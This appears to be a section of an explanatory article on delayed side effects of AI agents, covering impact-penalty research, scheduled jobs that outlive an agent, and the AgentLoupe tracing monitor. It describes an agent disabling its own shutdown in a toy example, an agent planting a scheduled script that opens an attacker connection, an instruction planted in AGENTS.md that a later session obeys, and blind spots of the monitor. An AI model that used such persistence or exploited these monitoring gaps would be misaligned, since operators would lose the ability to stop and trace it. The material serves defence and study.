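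Long delays weaken the penalty even when the model is correct. If the harm begins *n* steps after the action, the same calculation gives *D* = *γⁿ*. With *γ* = 0.9 and a delay of 30 daily steps, the penalty is about 0.04. A developer can bring *γ* closer to 1 or simulate a fixed period without discounting later steps. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, warns that the fixed period must be long enough to include the delayed effect. If an event triggers the effect, no fixed period is sure to be long enough.

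*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner et al., 2019) gives an example in which a comparison without rollouts makes the penalty far too small. An agent will shut down unless it chooses an action called "disable" within the first two steps. The penalty for disabling is based on how much it changes the agent's ability to stay on, compared with waiting. With *γ* = 0.9, the value of that ability is 10 if the agent disables the shutdown immediately and 9 if it waits, because it could still disable the shutdown at the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, while comparison with an actual shutdown would give 10. Rollouts correct this by following the waiting agent until it shuts down.

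In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna and colleagues identify another weakness. Rollouts that start from the current state give an agent no reason to undo a delayed effect it has already set in motion. Suppose the manager insists on the new folder name. After the rename, the backup fails in both simulated futures, so comparing them gives the agent no reason to correct the backup's settings. The paper recommends comparing instead with a world in which the agent had done nothing since the beginning. The backup succeeds in that world, so its failure still counts as a side effect.

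This comparison has its own drawback, which researchers call offsetting. An agent may undo the useful results of its work to make the world look as if it had never acted. For example, it might change the folder's name back after the manager has accepted the work.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) criticises simulations that assume the agent will do nothing after its action. Under that assumption, for example, an agent that jumps can't plan its landing. The shop's agent would have a similar problem when it changed the batteries' price just before correcting the pack size, because the simulation would leave out the second edit. The review suggests simulating what the agent would really do next. That would be fairer to actions with several steps, but the prediction would depend on the agent behaving as expected.

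A company could try a rough version of this method by keeping two test copies of its systems, making the agent's change in only one, and moving both clocks forward. The copies wouldn't include outside services such as the mailing company. Doing this for every edit would be slow and expensive, so it makes more sense for rare changes with serious consequences, such as a new workflow file.

### Why stopping the agent isn't enough

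When an operator shuts down an agent's background processes, the operating system frees their memory and closes the files they were using, but it doesn't delete those files or restore their earlier contents. A scheduler that was running before the agent started will continue to read its job list, including any job the agent added.

Some jobs depend on the agent's own program. For example, closing a Claude Code session stops its scheduled jobs, but Anthropic notes that reopening the session restores most of those that haven't expired. To stop them permanently, an operator also has to cancel them. To clean up properly, the operator needs a list of what the agent changed and what has since used those changes.

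### Tracing a later effect back to the agent

AgentLoupe, the monitoring program that Bao and colleagues developed, builds such a record on Linux computers. It attaches a numbered label to an agent's activity and passes the label on whenever one program hands something to another:

1. AgentLoupe reads the messages between the agent and its language model just before encryption or just after decryption. When it recognises a new prompt, it gives a new label to the part of the agent's process that sent it.
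2. If a labelled process starts another process, the new one receives the same label.
3. If a labelled process writes a file, AgentLoupe attaches the label to the operating system's internal record of that file.
4. When any process later opens or runs the file, it receives the label, even if the agent stopped days earlier.
5. If a labelled process sends data over a connection, AgentLoupe attaches the label to the socket, the endpoint that programs use to communicate. The process that receives the data then gets the label.

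The file links the scheduler to the agent's process, even if the two are otherwise unrelated. AgentLoupe works inside the operating system, so developers don't have to change the agent's code. It groups the recorded events by label, displays them and uses a language model to assess the risk.

Labels could easily spread too far. If each labelled file led to three more on average, one file would lead to 3⁵ = 243 after five rounds. AgentLoupe limits this by giving each new prompt a fresh label and recording a link to the old one, so that separate requests don't merge into a single chain. It also stops older labels from replacing newer ones.

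Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on two delayed pathways. In one, an agent saved a script and added an hourly job to run it. An hour later, the system's scheduler ran the script, which opened a connection that would have let an attacker control the computer. The script's label passed to the process that ran it and then to the connection. AgentLoupe traced the connection back to the original request through 165 log entries.

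In the other case, an agent wrote an instruction in the file AGENTS.md. A separate session then read the file and ran an unwanted but harmless command in response to an ordinary request. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file. In both cases, the language model that assessed the record rated it threat level 5 and correctly identified the stored change as part of the problem.

The monitoring slowed the agent by at most 8%, averaged over five runs of each task:

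| Task | Without monitoring | With AgentLoupe | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a software project | 167.1 seconds | 174.7 seconds | 4.5% |
| Writing a program | 100.4 seconds | 108.4 seconds | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 23.0 seconds | 24.8 seconds | 7.7% |

AgentLoupe's overhead is small enough for many uses, but its accuracy is still unknown. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often it labels unrelated activity or loses a label it should have kept. They chose both of the successful cases themselves, so those cases show only that the method can work.

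AgentLoupe also seems to miss some pathways. It keeps its labels in the memory of one computer's operating system, and Bao and colleagues don't describe a way to preserve them through a restart. They also don't describe passing labels to other computers, so tracing would probably stop when an agent uploaded a workflow file to GitHub. In the folder case, the backup looked for "Invoices" and found nothing, so it had no labelled file to open.

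Even an incomplete trace could help during repairs. After finding one harmful script, an operator could look up everything else with the same label and check it before another job runs. An executor could also use the labels to identify which of its inputs came from an agent, which it must do before it can limit its own permissions.

### Choosing between prevention, prediction and tracing

These defences require different knowledge and act at different times:

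| Approach | What someone has to know in advance | Does it act before the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention: write protection | Which files can start something | Yes |
| Prevention: approval of triggers or effects | Where to put the approval step | Yes, if the reviewer recognises the danger |
| Prevention: expiry | Which jobs can safely end, and when | Only if the job expires before doing harm |
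| Prevention: limits on executors | Who wrote the input and what they were allowed to do | Yes, if the harm needs extra permissions |
| Prevention: Agent-C | Which orders of tool calls are safe | Yes, for the agent's own calls |
| Prediction: inaction rollouts | How the environment works, including the trigger, and how far ahead to look | Yes |
| Tracing: AgentLoupe | Which computers to monitor | Usually not, though it may help prevent a repeat |

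Prediction requires the most knowledge, so it is least likely to help with a path that an audit missed. Tracing requires the least, but it usually happens too late to protect the first victim. That may be acceptable if the company can easily reverse the harm, as with a wrong label on a problem report, but not for a large payment or an email to every customer. Those actions should need approval immediately before they happen, whatever led to them.

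When something that should happen doesn't, there may be no action to approve and no file to trace, so a different kind of check is needed. The simplest protection for the invoices would have been an alert on Monday morning if no new copy had arrived. Whoever set it up would only need to know that a copy was due every week, and the alert would work whether an agent had renamed the folder, the schedule had expired or the disk was full.
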